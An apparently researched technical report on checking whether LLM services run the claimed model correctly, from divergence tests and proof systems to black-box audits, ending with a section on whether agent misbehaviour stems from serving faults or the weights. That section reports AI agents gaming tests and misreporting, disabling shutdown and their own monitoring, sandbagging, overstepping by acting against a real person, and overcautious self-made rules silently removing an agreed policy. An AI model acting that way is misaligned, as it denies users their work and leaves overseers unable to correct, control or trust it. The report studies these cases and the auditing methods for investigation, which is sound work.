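With 300 tokens, the AUC for 4-bit weights was above 0.999. A company that checks its servers constantly would also need to keep false alarms rare. For thresholds with at most 1% false alarms, the AUC was 0.977 with 300 tokens, and it took 1,000 tokens to reach 1.000.

The method needs many tokens because most of them match the trusted copy's even on a faulty server, and a matching token has a divergence of zero, so it adds no evidence of a fault. The server with 4-bit weights chose the same token as the trusted copy 93% of the time, compared with at least 97% for correct vLLM servers.

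### Which simulated bugs the test missed

Another experiment tested two sampler bugs, each affecting 1% of tokens. For those tokens, the sampler picked uniformly at random from the two most likely candidates in one bug and from the 32 most likely in the other. Token-DiFR detected both bugs in Llama 3.1 8B. In Qwen3-30B-A3B, it detected the 32-candidate bug but missed both the two-candidate bug and the change in temperature.

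The two-candidate bug is hard to detect because it often produces the same token as a correct sampler, and the wrong tokens it produces are still plausible. Averaging also dilutes a few large divergences with thousands of zeros. When Karvonen and colleagues set all but the most extreme 0.01% of scores to zero before averaging, they detected the bug perfectly with 10,000 tokens.

A simpler measure, cross-entropy, detected both errors that Token-DiFR missed. It is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the trusted copy gives each token the server sampled. A higher temperature makes the server sample unlikely tokens more often, which raises this average. The researchers recommend running several such measures at once, since each is better at finding a different kind of fault.

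Running the trusted copy on the same type and number of chips, with the same engine, also solved the problem. Token-DiFR then detected even the smallest errors in Qwen3-30B-A3B within a few thousand tokens.

The choice of which servers count as correct affected these results. When the team ran the unaltered Qwen3-30B-A3B weights in Hugging Face's software, the average divergence was 0.06, slightly more than the 0.05 from 4-bit weights in vLLM. They left the Hugging Face runs out of the main comparison because they considered the difference too large to accept as ordinary variation. A company that officially supported both programs could not exclude either one, so it would find real errors harder to detect.

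### Checking public services at temperature 0

At temperature 0, the server makes no random draw, so the test needs no seed. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used the test to check five public services that offered Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights anyone can download. They sent each service 2,000 prompts and compared the service's divergence with that of local copies run at different levels of precision.

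Groq's score fell between those of the 16-bit copy and a copy with an 8-bit KV cache, and SiliconFlow's was close to that of an 8-bit copy. Both results fit what the companies advertised. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra diverged more. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older chat template with a different system prompt, which probably explains much of their divergence. A high score therefore shows that the service differs from the reference in some way, but not that its model is worse.

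A dishonest service could pass this test by running the proper model only when the temperature is 0. The test would also miss a serving fault that affects only random sampling.

### Activation-DiFR

An error can slightly change the model's internal numbers, called activations, even when the chosen token stays the same. Activation-DiFR uses this to detect errors with far fewer tokens. While generating a reply, the server multiplies a token's activations, typically a list of at least 4,096 numbers, by a random matrix to get a much shorter list, perhaps eight numbers long. The trusted copy applies the same matrix to its own activations, and the distance between the two short lists is the score. Multiplying by such a matrix approximately preserves distances, so very different activations will usually produce very different short lists.

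The test detected 4-bit weights in Qwen3-30B-A3B with an AUC above 0.999 using two tokens. With false alarms limited to 1%, it needed four tokens. Detecting an 8-bit KV cache took about 16 tokens.

The server has to save the fingerprints while it generates a reply, so the method doesn't work on old conversations that lack them. The storage required depends on the hardware. Detecting an 8-bit cache almost perfectly took less than half a byte per token when the server and the trusted copy both ran on NVIDIA's H200 chip, but 30 bytes per token when the server used the older A100.

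Activation-DiFR does not check the sampler. A server could write any text, compute correct activations for it and pass. With at most 1% false alarms, the method did no better than chance at detecting the wrong seed or temperature. Using both methods would help narrow down the cause of a fault. If the activations match but the tokens diverge, the sampler is the likely cause. If the activations differ, something earlier has gone wrong, such as the arithmetic, the cached data or the weights that the server loaded.

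### Replacing one component at a time

To locate a fault more precisely, an investigator can replay the same requests on the suspect system, replacing one component at a time with a trusted version and keeping everything else the same. They can change the tokenizer, empty the cache, run each request alone instead of in a batch, move it to another type of chip, or use a different sampler.

Keeping everything else the same can take special software. *AgentReplay* (2026), a tool for comparing serving systems, replays recorded token IDs so that two systems process the same conversation. Some models send each token through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts, and the choice of experts can depend on other requests in the batch. NVIDIA's Megatron-LM software can load a recorded choice and make the model repeat it.

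The results below are invented. They are for a fault like the top-k bug that Anthropic found in 2025, which depended on the batch size and affected only TPUs.

| Component replaced | Bad replies per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Tokenizer | 52 |
| Cache (emptied) | 49 |
| Batch (request runs alone) | 11 |
| Chip | 9 |
| Sampler (exact top-k instead of approximate) | 10 |
| All five | 10 |

The differences among the first three rows could easily be due to chance. Each of the next three changes returns the failure rate to normal, because the fault occurs only when a particular batch size, a TPU and approximate top-k are used together. An engineer who changed only the chip would blame the hardware. A change that restores the normal rate therefore identifies a condition the fault requires, but that condition may not be the defect. To find the defect, the engineer has to check which component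 violates its specification. In this case, the top-k operation is at fault because it fails to return the highest-scoring tokens.

Comparing several implementations of a component can show which one is wrong. *TokTier* (2026), which presents a faster tokenizer for long conversations, replayed recorded sessions and found disagreements with a widely used production tokenizer in 39 of 40 sampled sessions. It then compared five implementations and traced the error to the production tokenizer. When two texts shared at least their first 4,096 characters, as when a new message is added to a long conversation, encoding the first could change the token numbers that tokenizer returned for the second.

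The wrong output had the right number of tokens, so it would have passed a length check. Every test that started with a fresh tokenizer also passed. A replacement test therefore has to reproduce a component's earlier inputs as well as its current one.

For cache faults, the GRIEF tool described in *Continuous Discovery of Vulnerabilities in LLM Serving Systems with Fuzzing* can also record when the server assigns and releases each block. An investigator can then look for the mistake in those records instead of inferring it from changes in the replies.

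### When the trusted copy gives the wrong answer

A trusted copy cannot reveal a bug that it shares with the server. Token-DiFR is most sensitive when both sides use the same chips and software, but that is also when they are most likely to share a bug. A company could keep a matching copy to detect small changes and an independent copy to detect shared bugs. Comparisons with the independent copy would need a wider allowance for ordinary variation.

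A sensible reply to a damaged prompt will also pass the check if the investigator gives the copy the tokens the server received rather than the intended ones.

If the server draws one extra random number, every later token is sampled with a different random number from the one the trusted copy uses. The effect resembles using the wrong seed, which gave an average divergence of 0.27 in the Qwen3-30B-A3B tests, more than five times that of 4-bit weights. Replies sampled with the wrong seed are just as good, and their average cross-entropy was the same as the reference's. High divergence with normal cross-entropy is therefore a reason to check the random numbers first.

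Speculative decoding makes this check harder. At temperatures above 0, each token may be a proposal from the small model, a replacement for a rejected proposal, or an extra token that the main model adds when it accepts all the proposals. The server would have to record which kind each token was. Karvonen and colleagues outline a way to check such replies but have not tested it.

Speculative decoding can also change the text at temperature 0. In *Vega-Fafnir* (2026), which used BF16 arithmetic, 60% of replies had diverged from ordinary decoding by the 128th token, although none of 60 replies changed when ordinary decoding was repeated. That is ten times the rate in *Text Speeding Itself Up*, perhaps partly because that study used a 16-bit format that keeps more digits than BF16. Here too, the score gap where replies diverge is a better guide than how much text differs.

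If nobody recorded the seeds, cross-entropy is a reasonable substitute, though it needs about 5 to 10 times as many tokens to detect errors such as quantization. A dishonest provider can also evade it. Karvonen and colleagues lowered the temperature of compressed models until their average cross-entropy matched the reference. Cross-entropy then detected the compression little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still detected it. An accidental fault is unlikely to produce such a match.

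Faults that disappear on replay mainly make the cause harder to find. Checking against the trusted copy can still catch an absurd token that a flipped bit produced, but if the server no longer makes the error, replacing its components one by one will not show which one caused it.

### Cryptographic proofs of inference

The checks so far require the model's weights, which many companies keep secret. A cryptographic proof would let customers check a reply without them. The provider first publishes a commitment, a short code that ties the provider to one set of weights. With each reply, it then sends a proof that the committed model produced that reply from that prompt. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes one such system, FlashProve, which the company released in November 2026.

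The main obstacle is computational overhead. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) measured an earlier system, zkLLM, at 388 seconds for a single run of a 7-billion-parameter model. FlashProve handles a model with 400 billion parameters, but Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, gives its overhead as 70 to 95 times that of ordinary inference.

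The system in *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU to prove 4,096 tokens from a 32-billion-parameter model. Across the models and lengths tested, a proof took 41 to 50 times as long as the computation. Sable checks every token in the reply, the random sampling and the decision to stop, whereas a FlashProve proof by default checks only that one token was the highest-scoring choice. But Sable's proofs can gradually reveal the weights, so it suits only models whose weights are already public.

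*Seal, Then Sample* (Lim and Yong, 2026) reduces the work of proving a computation by proving only part of it. The server commits to the intermediate results between all the chunks of the model before it learns which chunks it must prove. For a 70-billion-parameter model, it proved the first and last chunks and three of the other 161. If one of those 161 chunks were wrong, an audit would have a 1.9% chance of including it. If a fault corrupted one of them in every reply, it would take 160 separate audits to catch it with 95% probability. A one-time hardware error would almost certainly go undetected.

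A valid proof is also little evidence of quality. Proofs need exact arithmetic, so Sable and FlashProve replace the original model with a version that calculates in integers. For Qwen2.5-32B, Sable's version agreed with the BF16 original on the most likely token at 86.3% of positions. The loss on practical tests was smaller, with accuracy on two Qwen3 models falling by at most 1.6 points on a broad knowledge test and 1.7 points on school math problems.

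Lim and Yong had a more serious problem with an early version of a small model. Their conversion kept too few digits in the numbers that pass from layer to layer, and the model produced nonsense. A proof could correctly certify that nonsense as the output of the committed model. They also point out that proving a reply with the integer version is not evidence that an earlier floating-point run took place. If a company served the original model and proved the integer version afterward, the proof would not show whether a fault had affected the user's reply.

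If the served model and the proven model are the same, a full proof would be very useful for finding the cause of a bad reply. Suppose a reply contains dangerous medical advice and comes with a valid proof of every token. A fault in the arithmetic, cache or sampler would then be extremely unlikely, leaving the committed model or its input as the cause. If a bug in the product removed the patient's allergy from the conversation before the request reached the server, the proof would still be valid, because it would cover the shortened conversation.

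## What outsiders can establish without the weights

A customer or independent auditor knows what text they sent and what came back, but not which server handled the request, what the product layer added to it, or which weights the server had loaded. Some services also return a few token probabilities. Cai, Shi and colleagues surveyed 11 providers in March 2025 for *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025). Four returned no probabilities, and the rest returned them for at most the 20 most likely tokens. Several companies had already restricted an option that let researchers reconstruct the full list.

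### Comparing two sets of replies

An outsider can test from text alone whether two sets of replies come from the same distribution. They send the same prompts many times to two services, or to one service on two dates. Suppose a prompt asks for the name of a fruit, and the model answers "apple" in 70 of 100 replies in January and 50 of 100 in March. The outsider shuffles all 200 replies, splits them into two groups of 100, and repeats this thousands of times to see whether chance could explain the gap. Fewer than 1% of the shuffles would produce a gap of 20 or more, so the distribution has probably changed.

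Longer replies rarely repeat exactly, so the test needs a measure of similarity. One version of the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) test counts the positions at which two replies have the same token or character. It adds the average agreement within each of the two sets, then subtracts twice the average agreement between them. If the averages are 12 and 10 within the sets and 9 between them, the result is 4. Two sets from the same distribution would give about zero. As before, shuffling replies between the sets shows how far chance can move the result.

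Cai and colleagues used this test to look for 8-bit copies of Llama models. It worked best on the larger models when every reply came from the 8-bit copy. When only 20% of replies came from it, the detection rate fell to about 5%, the same as the false-alarm rate. On smaller models, the test detected the copy less than 20% of the time, even when every reply came from it.

The other text-based methods in the study did no better at detecting compression. Classifiers trained on 10,000 replies from each version tried to tell the original from the compressed copy and were right about half the time, no better than chance. Asking a model what it is revealed its family at best, and a hidden system prompt could change the answer. On a broad knowledge test, the original Llama-3-70B and its 8-bit copy scored nearly the same, 78.2% and 77.8%. A dishonest provider could also recognize well-known test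 questions and send only those to the real model. Exact matching failed too, because none of 100 temperature-0 replies from the services matched a local copy's, as expected from the rounding differences described earlier.

### Ranking one reply among a hundred

If the claimed model's weights are public, an outsider can run a copy and needs far fewer replies from the service. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) send 100 ordinary prompts to the service once each and generate 100 replies to each prompt with their own copy. The copy orders possible next tokens from most to least likely, and a reply scores higher the further down this list its tokens tend to be. The rank of the service's reply is the share of the 100 local replies it outscores, so a reply that outscores 37 of them has a rank of 0.37.

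If the service runs the same model with the same settings as the copy, each rank is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so the 100 ranks should spread evenly over that range. If they bunch together, the service differs from the copy. The test sends each prompt only once, so it resembles normal traffic, and a dishonest provider would find it hard to recognize and evade.

The researchers varied the share of replies that came from a substitute, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. For 4-bit copies of three small models, the average was between 39% and 64%. For 8-bit copies, it was 5% for two of the models, no better than the false-alarm rate, and 13% for the third. Hidden system prompts designed to remove a model's restrictions were much easier to detect, at 86% or more.

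A trivial difference in output can make a commercial service appear to run a different model. The MMD test flagged Hugging Face's version of Mistral-7B in every trial, but the rank test flagged it in only 19%. Zhu and colleagues traced the disagreement to a missing space at the start of each reply. The MMD test compares characters position by position, so losing that space shifts all the others. After they restored the space, the MMD test flagged the service in 21% of trials.

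### API-TAIL

These comparisons work best when the outsider knows what settings an honest service would use. But honest providers choose different temperatures, filters and default system prompts, and usually don't publish them. Some also penalize repetition. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, therefore test against a composite null hypothesis, the assumption that the replies came from the claimed model under any one of a family of legitimate configurations.

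API-TAIL tries to detect providers that bill every request at one model's price but answer some requests with a cheaper model. A change of settings shifts all the replies somewhat, whereas a substitute model produces some very unusual replies and doesn't affect the others. The method therefore tries to remove the general shift and then count the unusual replies.

It begins by running the claimed model over each reply to measure how surprising each token is. The surprise of a token is s = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives it. The model's probabilities also determine the average surprise H to expect at that position and its variance σ². The score for the whole reply is

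z = Σ(s − H) / √Σσ²

A typical reply scores near 0, and a score of 3 means that the reply is three standard deviations more surprising than expected.

Next, the auditor finds the temperature at which the scores of all the replies sum as close to zero as possible. If an honest service ran at temperature 1.0 but the auditor had assumed 0.7, its replies would generally look too surprising, and recalculating at 1.0 would correct this. If 20 of 200 replies came from another model, the other 180 would keep the fitted temperature near its true value, so the 20 could still stand out. In one test, replacing 10% of the replies raised the fitted temperature only from 0.50 to 0.57.

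The auditor then counts the replies that score above 3. To set a limit, Mei and colleagues ran the claimed model in 16 to 19 configurations and simulated thousands of honest audits in each. For each configuration, they found the count that no more than 5% of honest audits exceed, then used the highest of these counts as the limit. The limit was between 5 and 8 replies out of 200. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, a limit of 1 would have been enough, so allowing for this many configurations makes the test considerably less sensitive.

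### Results on real services

Mei and colleagues tried the method on 26 services that offered Qwen3.8-27B or Gemma-4-31B-it through OpenRouter, a marketplace for models. They classed these services as honest based on the providers' descriptions and a short check that each service applied the temperature setting. With 200 requests per audit, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%, and all but three services had rates below 1%.

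The false-alarm rate depended heavily on which configurations counted as honest service. When the researchers left out the ones with repetition penalties, the rate for the Qwen developer's own service rose from at most 3.5% to 26.9%, so an auditor using the narrower set would often have wrongly accused the developer of not serving its own model.

The table gives the chance of detecting a provider that claims to serve Qwen3.8-27B but answers 10% of requests with something else. Short replies had at most 30 tokens and were generated at a fixed temperature. Long replies had up to 400 tokens and were generated with the provider's default settings.

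| Substitute | Short, 200 requests | Short, 400 requests | Long, 200 requests | Long, 400 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 96% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from an outside provider | 33% | 62% | 69% | 93% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer | 42% | 71% | 0% | 0% |

With 200 requests, an audit detected substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of the 16 combinations of substitute, claimed model and reply length. Each audit cost less than 16 cents in API charges and took two to eight minutes on one GPU. Under the same strict calibration, adapted versions of the rank test and the MMD test never detected 10% substitution in the main short-reply tests.

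The last row of the table is a serious exception. Even when a quarter of the long replies came from the developer's copy of the older model, API-TAIL detected the substitution at most 7% of the time. It detected the same older model from the outside provider fairly well, so the developer's default settings probably made the replies look less unusual. A provider that knew about the test might be able to choose such settings deliberately.

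The detection rates also come from simulated mixtures. The substitute's replies came from real services, but the researchers generated the rest themselves with default settings. Substitution by a provider with unusual settings could be easier or harder to detect.

### From a difference to a cause

A failed test is strong evidence that the service's replies do not have the expected distribution, but new weights, a changed system prompt, heavy compression or a bug can each cause that. One provider openly adds its own system prompt. API-TAIL flagged it in 79% of audits with short replies and 99% of audits with long ones, although the provider may well have been running the right model.

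The family of legitimate configurations also determines which changes count as faults. Mei and colleagues included 8-bit and 4-bit copies of the weights, so compressed models largely pass the test by design. Services that ran 4-bit weights nearly always passed on short replies. A customer who had paid for the full-precision model would need a narrower family to detect compression.

Passing an audit is weak evidence against a rare serving fault. Suppose every position in a 30-token reply had the probabilities from the first section's invented example at temperature 1. One stray Korean word among otherwise typical tokens would give the reply a score of only about 1, and it would take four such words to push the score above 3. The constrained-sampling bug in Codex affected fewer than one session in 400, so a 200-request audit of a similar fault would include an average of at most 0.5 affected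 replies. Sticky routing could also send every audit request to unaffected servers.

Cai and colleagues suggest that providers run models inside trusted execution environments, protected areas of a chip that can certify which software and weights they have loaded. In a test with 64 simultaneous requests, this reduced throughput by about 3%. Certification would settle whether the provider had substituted the weights, but certified software can still contain a bug, and customers cannot use the method unless the provider offers it.

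### When the weights are secret

Outsiders have no reference copy of models such as Claude or GPT-6, so they can compare a service only with itself at another time or with another company's installation of the same model. Either way, both sides may share a fault that was there from the beginning.

A comparison over time requires replies from before the suspected change, but people usually start collecting evidence after they notice a problem. The earlier replies should cover several days and times of day, so the outsider can measure how much the service normally varies. If Monday's replies differ from Tuesday's, a difference between March and April is weaker evidence of a change. Few users keep such a collection, but many have logs of their own work.

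### The audit of 6,852 Claude Code sessions

Stella Laurenzo's audit, mentioned earlier, used logs of this kind. benvanik (2026) published a version with the same totals on GitHub, titled *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, and explained that Claude had produced it from his own data. The sessions come from four software projects between January 30 and April 1, 2026. The table shows some of the changes.

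| Measure | Jan. 30 to Feb. 12 | Feb. 13 to Mar. 7 | Mar. 8 to 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files read per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the model had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

The audit also estimates the length of the model's thinking after Claude Code stopped displaying it. Each block of thinking carries a coded signature, and in 7,146 blocks with visible text, the length of the signature and the length of the thinking had a correlation of 0.97. By this measure, a typical block shrank from about 2,200 characters in early February to 720 by the end of the month.

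The audit links the decline to the hiding of the model's thinking, which began on March 5, but by its own estimates most of the drop came earlier. Replying as bcherny, Anthropic's Boris Cherny offered another explanation for the February drop. Adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how long to think, had become the default on February 9, around the launch of Claude Opus 4.6. New weights and a new way of allocating thinking therefore arrived at about the same time, and the audit's tables do not separate sessions by model.

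None of the three causes Anthropic later identified can explain the February decline, because the first took effect on March 4. The reasoning bug overlaps only the last week of the logs, and the length limit was introduced two weeks after the logs end. InfoQ considers the audit's symptoms a close match for all three causes, but at most two could have produced them. The audit is better evidence that something changed in these projects than that Anthropic's account is complete or correct.

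The work was also changing. In February the user ran one to three sessions at a time, and in early March he ran five to ten or more, across ten projects. Different tasks and less supervision could alter every measure in the table. The measures were also unstable from week to week. Files read per edit fell from 21.8 in the week of January 26 to 6.3 the next week, a larger drop than any later one, and both weeks were at least partly in the period the audit treats as good.

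Another of the audit's measures is weaker than it looks. The user wrote a program to catch phrases such as "good stopping point" and make the model continue. The program intervened 173 times after March 8 and never before. But he added each phrase in response to a particular incident, so the count before March 8 may be zero partly because the program did not exist yet, as well as because the model behaved well.

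Repeating old tasks at high effort, as suggested earlier, would have tested only the effort setting. Cherny also named a setting that turns off adaptive thinking, so the user could have tested the two changes separately. If neither setting had restored the earlier behavior, the cause could still have been new weights or a serving fault.

### The Codex subprocess bug

An outsider can learn much more when the suspect software runs on their own computer. Codex's command-line program does, and its source code is public. In the investigation of slow tools in Codex introduced earlier, johnzfitch compared the output of a command that prints LD_LIBRARY_PATH, one of the library settings involved. The command showed the user's folders when run in an ordinary terminal, but nothing when run through Codex. Everything else was the same, so Codex must have been removing the setting.

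He traced the removal to a security measure that OpenAI had merged on September 30, 2025. The code ran before the main program started, and so before logging or performance tools could observe it. It was also hard to find because, according to a comment in the code, which OpenAI later removed, debug builds (the versions programmers use to look for errors) skipped the measure so that it would not interfere with debugging. An engineer who investigated with a debug build would have found tools running at normal speed.

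johnzfitch reported the bug on January 8, 2026, and OpenAI merged the fix the next day. The public code confirms his diagnosis, since the fix simply stops Codex's command-line program from calling the routine. OpenAI explained that it had added the measure as a precaution and not in response to a known security problem. It kept the routine in a separate component that passes requests to the model.

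Some of his claims go beyond this evidence. He presents the bug as the root cause that OpenAI's specialists missed, but, as noted earlier, it cannot explain the September complaints Tibo's team was investigating. He also reports slowdowns of 100 to 300 times for work that should run on a GPU, but gives no timings for them. The bug slowed some users' tools without changing the model, so it is consistent with the review's finding of no single large cause.

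## Misbehavior that looks deliberate

Some failures look deliberate. An agent may damage the work a user gave it, deny having changed a file, or carry on after being told to stop. Engineers can repair a serving fault that causes such behavior, but if the weights caused it, the remedy depends on why the model misbehaved. As *If we had a misalignment warning shot* explains, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands should be enough for a confused model, but a model that meant to evade oversight would find a way around the filter.

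### Why random corruption seldom looks like a plan

Suppose an agent deletes a failing test and reports that all tests passed. The command and the report take about 60 tokens, and each token has to fit the ones before it. If a fault picked every token at random, and one token in 100 were acceptable at each step, the chance of 60 acceptable tokens in a row would be 1 in 10¹²⁰. The output would almost certainly be gibberish, like the text ChatGPT produced during its 2024 fault.

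A subtler fault picks among plausible tokens, but it does not consistently favor harmful ones. Suppose an act of sabotage takes five separate harmful decisions, and a model without the fault makes each one 5% of the time. Now suppose a bug makes the sampler choose between the two most likely options with equal probability 1% of the time, and the harmful option is always the second most likely. The chance of each harmful decision rises from 5% to 5.45%, and the chance of all five rises only from about 3 in 10 million to about 5 in 10 million.

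Experiments with hardware errors support the same conclusion. Sun, Coalson and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Model Inference*, injected more than 13 million faults into small models and found that performance fell by 2.28% on average and by 13.09% at most. On reasoning tasks, models that worked step by step were more reliable because they could recover from a corrupted token. These tests used exam questions, translations and summaries, so they are only indirect evidence about agents that can delete files.

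### One wrong step and a coherent continuation

The five decisions in the example are independent, which is unrealistic. Once a model has taken a harmful step, that step becomes part of its input and can make the next harmful step likely, in which case the fault has to cause only the first one.

A serving fault that hides part of the context can make a model appear to misbehave deliberately. Suppose a user tells an agent to leave the monitoring settings alone, but a damaged cache block hides that instruction from the model. The agent turns monitoring off because it slows the task, and appears to disobey. If the fault instead hides the record of the change, the agent may later deny having made it and appear to lie, even though every token in the denial is probable given the context the model received.

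Faults do more harm at some points in a reply than at others. Huang and colleagues injected 100 faults at every fourth token, from the 4th to the 64th, of a model's answer to one math problem. At most positions the final answer was still right nearly every time, but at two positions accuracy fell by up to 10%. They suspect that sensitive positions hold tokens the rest of the reasoning depends on, such as numbers used in the calculation.

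Whether a bad first step leads to further harm also depends on the model's weights. In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues place Claude models partway through a task in which sabotage has already begun and check whether they continue it. A model that readily continued could turn one corrupted step into prolonged harm.

A coherent course of action is good evidence that the server was working properly during the later steps, but little evidence that it was during the first. A single fault is a poor explanation when the behavior requires several unlikely steps or recurs in separate sessions on different servers.

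### The resampling test

To find out whether the weights would have produced the misbehavior without a serving fault, an investigator can restore the state just before it happened, including the conversation, files, tools and settings. They then run the model from that point many times on a trusted system and count how often the misbehavior recurs.

If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no recurrence in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. For 300 runs, this chance falls to 5% when p is 0.99%, so seeing no recurrence puts the rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. If the act recurs in 12 of the 300 runs, the best estimate is 4%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 2% to 7%.

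Twelve recurrences would show that the weights can produce the act without the suspect server. A fault on that server might still have made the act more common, so the investigator should also run the test there. A rate of 20% on the suspect server would suggest that the weights and a server fault both contributed.

The choice of restart point can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a serving fault wrote a wrong token into the conversation at step 11 and the agent did the damage at step 30. A restart at step 30 includes the wrong token, so the damaging act may recur in nearly every run, and the server may seem not to be at fault. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* suggests restarting from different points, as in a binary search. If the act recurs in 88% of runs that start just after step 11 but 1% of those that start just before it, step 11 needs a closer look.

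The saved text does not include damage to the KV cache, so an act that depended directly on that damage should disappear no matter where in the text a rerun starts.

The UK's AI Security Institute used a version of this test after a model took unauthorized action against a real person during a security evaluation in July 2026. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) explains that the team summarized the conversation up to a key moment, gave the model the summary and let it continue for up to 50 turns. Another program simulated the tools, so nothing the model did could affect anyone.

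The team also edited the summary to see what information would stop the act. The act recurred in every run even after 16 edits indicating that the target was a real person outside the test. When the team also added an explicit instruction not to proceed, it recurred in 3 of 25 runs (12%), though with so few runs the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 31%. A serving fault isn't needed to explain an act that recurs this often.

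### What can distort the count

A restored environment is rarely identical to the original. An agent may have used a website that has since changed, and a simulated tool may return something the real one would not. If the act depended on an odd error message, a replay without that message may not reproduce it, and investigators could wrongly blame the server.

The model may also recognize the test. Järviniemi and colleagues excluded one model, GPT-6 Astra, from their replays because it was too aware of the simulation. In a separate set of simulated tasks, its reasoning in 89% of runs included a statement that its tool results were fabricated. Such awareness could raise the count, because a model that believes nothing is real may act more freely than it would in use, or lower it, because a model that suspects a test of its conduct may behave better.

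A model's own failures can be inconsistent too. Anthropic tested several reasoning models and found that their errors became less consistent the longer they reasoned and acted. A failure that occurs after a long task and rarely recurs may therefore still come from the model.

A bound of 1% also does not rule out a serious problem. If the weights produce a harmful act once in 100,000 tasks, there will be about ten a day in a service that handles a million tasks a day. A test of 300 runs would have a 0.3% chance of producing even one.

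For rare acts, the investigator can instead use the trusted-copy check described earlier, which gives the probability of one exact command. An agent can usually do the same damage with many different commands, so a tiny probability for the recorded command doesn't show that the act was equally unlikely.

### From the weights to intent

Even a high count does not establish intent. Anthropic saw a model in a simulated AI company secretly alter machine-learning work and let the run appear successful, so a model's weights can produce such behavior without a serving fault. But *Model Incrimination*, which studies six settings where models behave worryingly, argues that behavior alone can't prove misalignment because confusion can cause the same acts.

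*If we had a misalignment warning shot* calls an act misaligned if the model knew the act violated the user's intent and did it anyway, and a mistake if the model did not realize it was causing harm. The paper lists ten alarming cases that turned out to have more benign explanations. In one, models solving math problems disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down. They stopped once the instructions made clear that allowing the shutdown took priority over finishing the problems.

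Investigators can test an explanation by changing the situation and checking whether the model behaves as the explanation predicts. In one investigation, Kimi K2 Thinking had to save a small change to a programming library, but existing errors in the library blocked it. In 13% of runs, the model broke its instructions by bypassing the block instead of fixing the errors. It did this less often when there were fewer errors to fix, which suggests that it was avoiding work. When the investigators let it choose how thoroughly someone would review the change, it did not favor the review that would miss the shortcut. They concluded that the model was lazy but found no substantial evidence of misalignment, and warned that their test might have missed it.

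Such conclusions are often disputed. In the discussion of *Why did my model do that*, an investigator thought the evidence was consistent with OpenAI's o3 having underperformed because it was confused. A critic replied that confusion could not explain all of the underperformance, because removing it took a lot of explicit instruction. Companies can also be uncertain. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents running on its models had weakened the company's monitoring. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported that the company did not yet have a "satisfying explanation" for the behavior.

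### The November 2026 dispute over Claude

On November 24, 2026, the developer Pietro Schirano wrote that Claude models used for machine-learning research would "sabotage the work at every stage". Pearl (2026), in *One AI Company's 'Overcaution' Seems to Be Many Users' 'Sabotage'*, reports that Schirano had built a tool to send such work to rival models. Many users on Reddit described the same experience, and some suspected that Anthropic wanted to hold back competitors.

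KIberblick's *Claude als Saboteur?* (2026) describes a test by another developer, Astropulse, who said he had been skeptical. He compared a model that Claude had supervised for 24,000 training steps with one that Google's Gemini Neon had trained for 4,000. He also had Gemini audit his other projects, and said the audit found active decisions to slow down his tools.

With only one pair of models, we can't tell sabotage from a poor choice of training settings. The audit is weak evidence too, because almost any slow code reflects a decision that someone could call active. The audit would be more convincing if Gemini had reviewed code from several sources without knowing which came from Claude.

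Jake Kozloski, who runs a dating company, said Claude had silently added rules to ignore users' skin-tone preferences and had sabotaged a model for estimating IQ. By his account, the agent seemed to agree to add a race policy, then removed it without reporting the removal.

Edwin Arbus of Anthropic replied to Schirano that "we don't degrade answers about AI research at serving time". He added that Anthropic had limited some of Fable 5.2's research skills, such as writing kernels, during training, which left it about as capable as Opus 5.5 in those areas. Two days later, he wrote that Claude had not been trained to sabotage work. He said some reports looked like "overcaution", in which the model sticks too rigidly to rules it has made for itself during a long task.

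The suspicion had a precedent in Anthropic's release of Fable 5 in June 2026. The model's documentation said that hidden safeguards would make it less effective at certain tasks, through methods such as changing the prompt, adding numbers to the model's activations to steer its behavior, and attaching small sets of extra weights. According to KIberblick, Anthropic applied such safeguards to some language-model research for the first two days. Anthropic later apologized for making "the wrong tradeoff".

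The company intends this kind of restriction, so it is not a serving fault. But a user who gets a worse reply without notice can't tell whether a restriction or a fault caused it. The table separates the four main explanations for the November complaints.

| Explanation | Expected pattern | Most direct test |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction at serving time | Replies get worse when the service classifies a request as AI research | Anthropic repeats the requests with any such restriction off |
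| Limits from training | The same skills are weak in every session, including short ones | Compare Fable 5.2 with earlier Claude models on kernels and on unrelated programming |
| Overcaution | Trouble begins in long tasks, after the model has made itself a rule | Remove the rule and resume from the same point |
| Plain error | Mistakes are as common in equally difficult work on other subjects | Compare error rates on matched tasks |

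An outsider could also give Claude the same code many times, describing it as AI research in half the runs and as weather forecasting in the other half. Suppose 24 of 200 runs in the first group contain a harmful change that nobody requested, compared with 8 of 200 in the second. Chance alone would produce a gap that large in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments. The result would be evidence against plain error and against most serving faults, since the effects of a flipped bit or a broken sampler do not depend on the subject of the work. It would not show whether the cause was training or a restriction applied at serving time, because either could respond to the description. Only Anthropic could determine which, by running the same weights without any restriction.

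In the first reply, Arbus concedes part of the users' case, since Anthropic did deliberately make one model weaker at some research. That could explain slow or poor kernels in Fable 5.2, but not an agent that agrees to a policy, removes it and doesn't report the removal.

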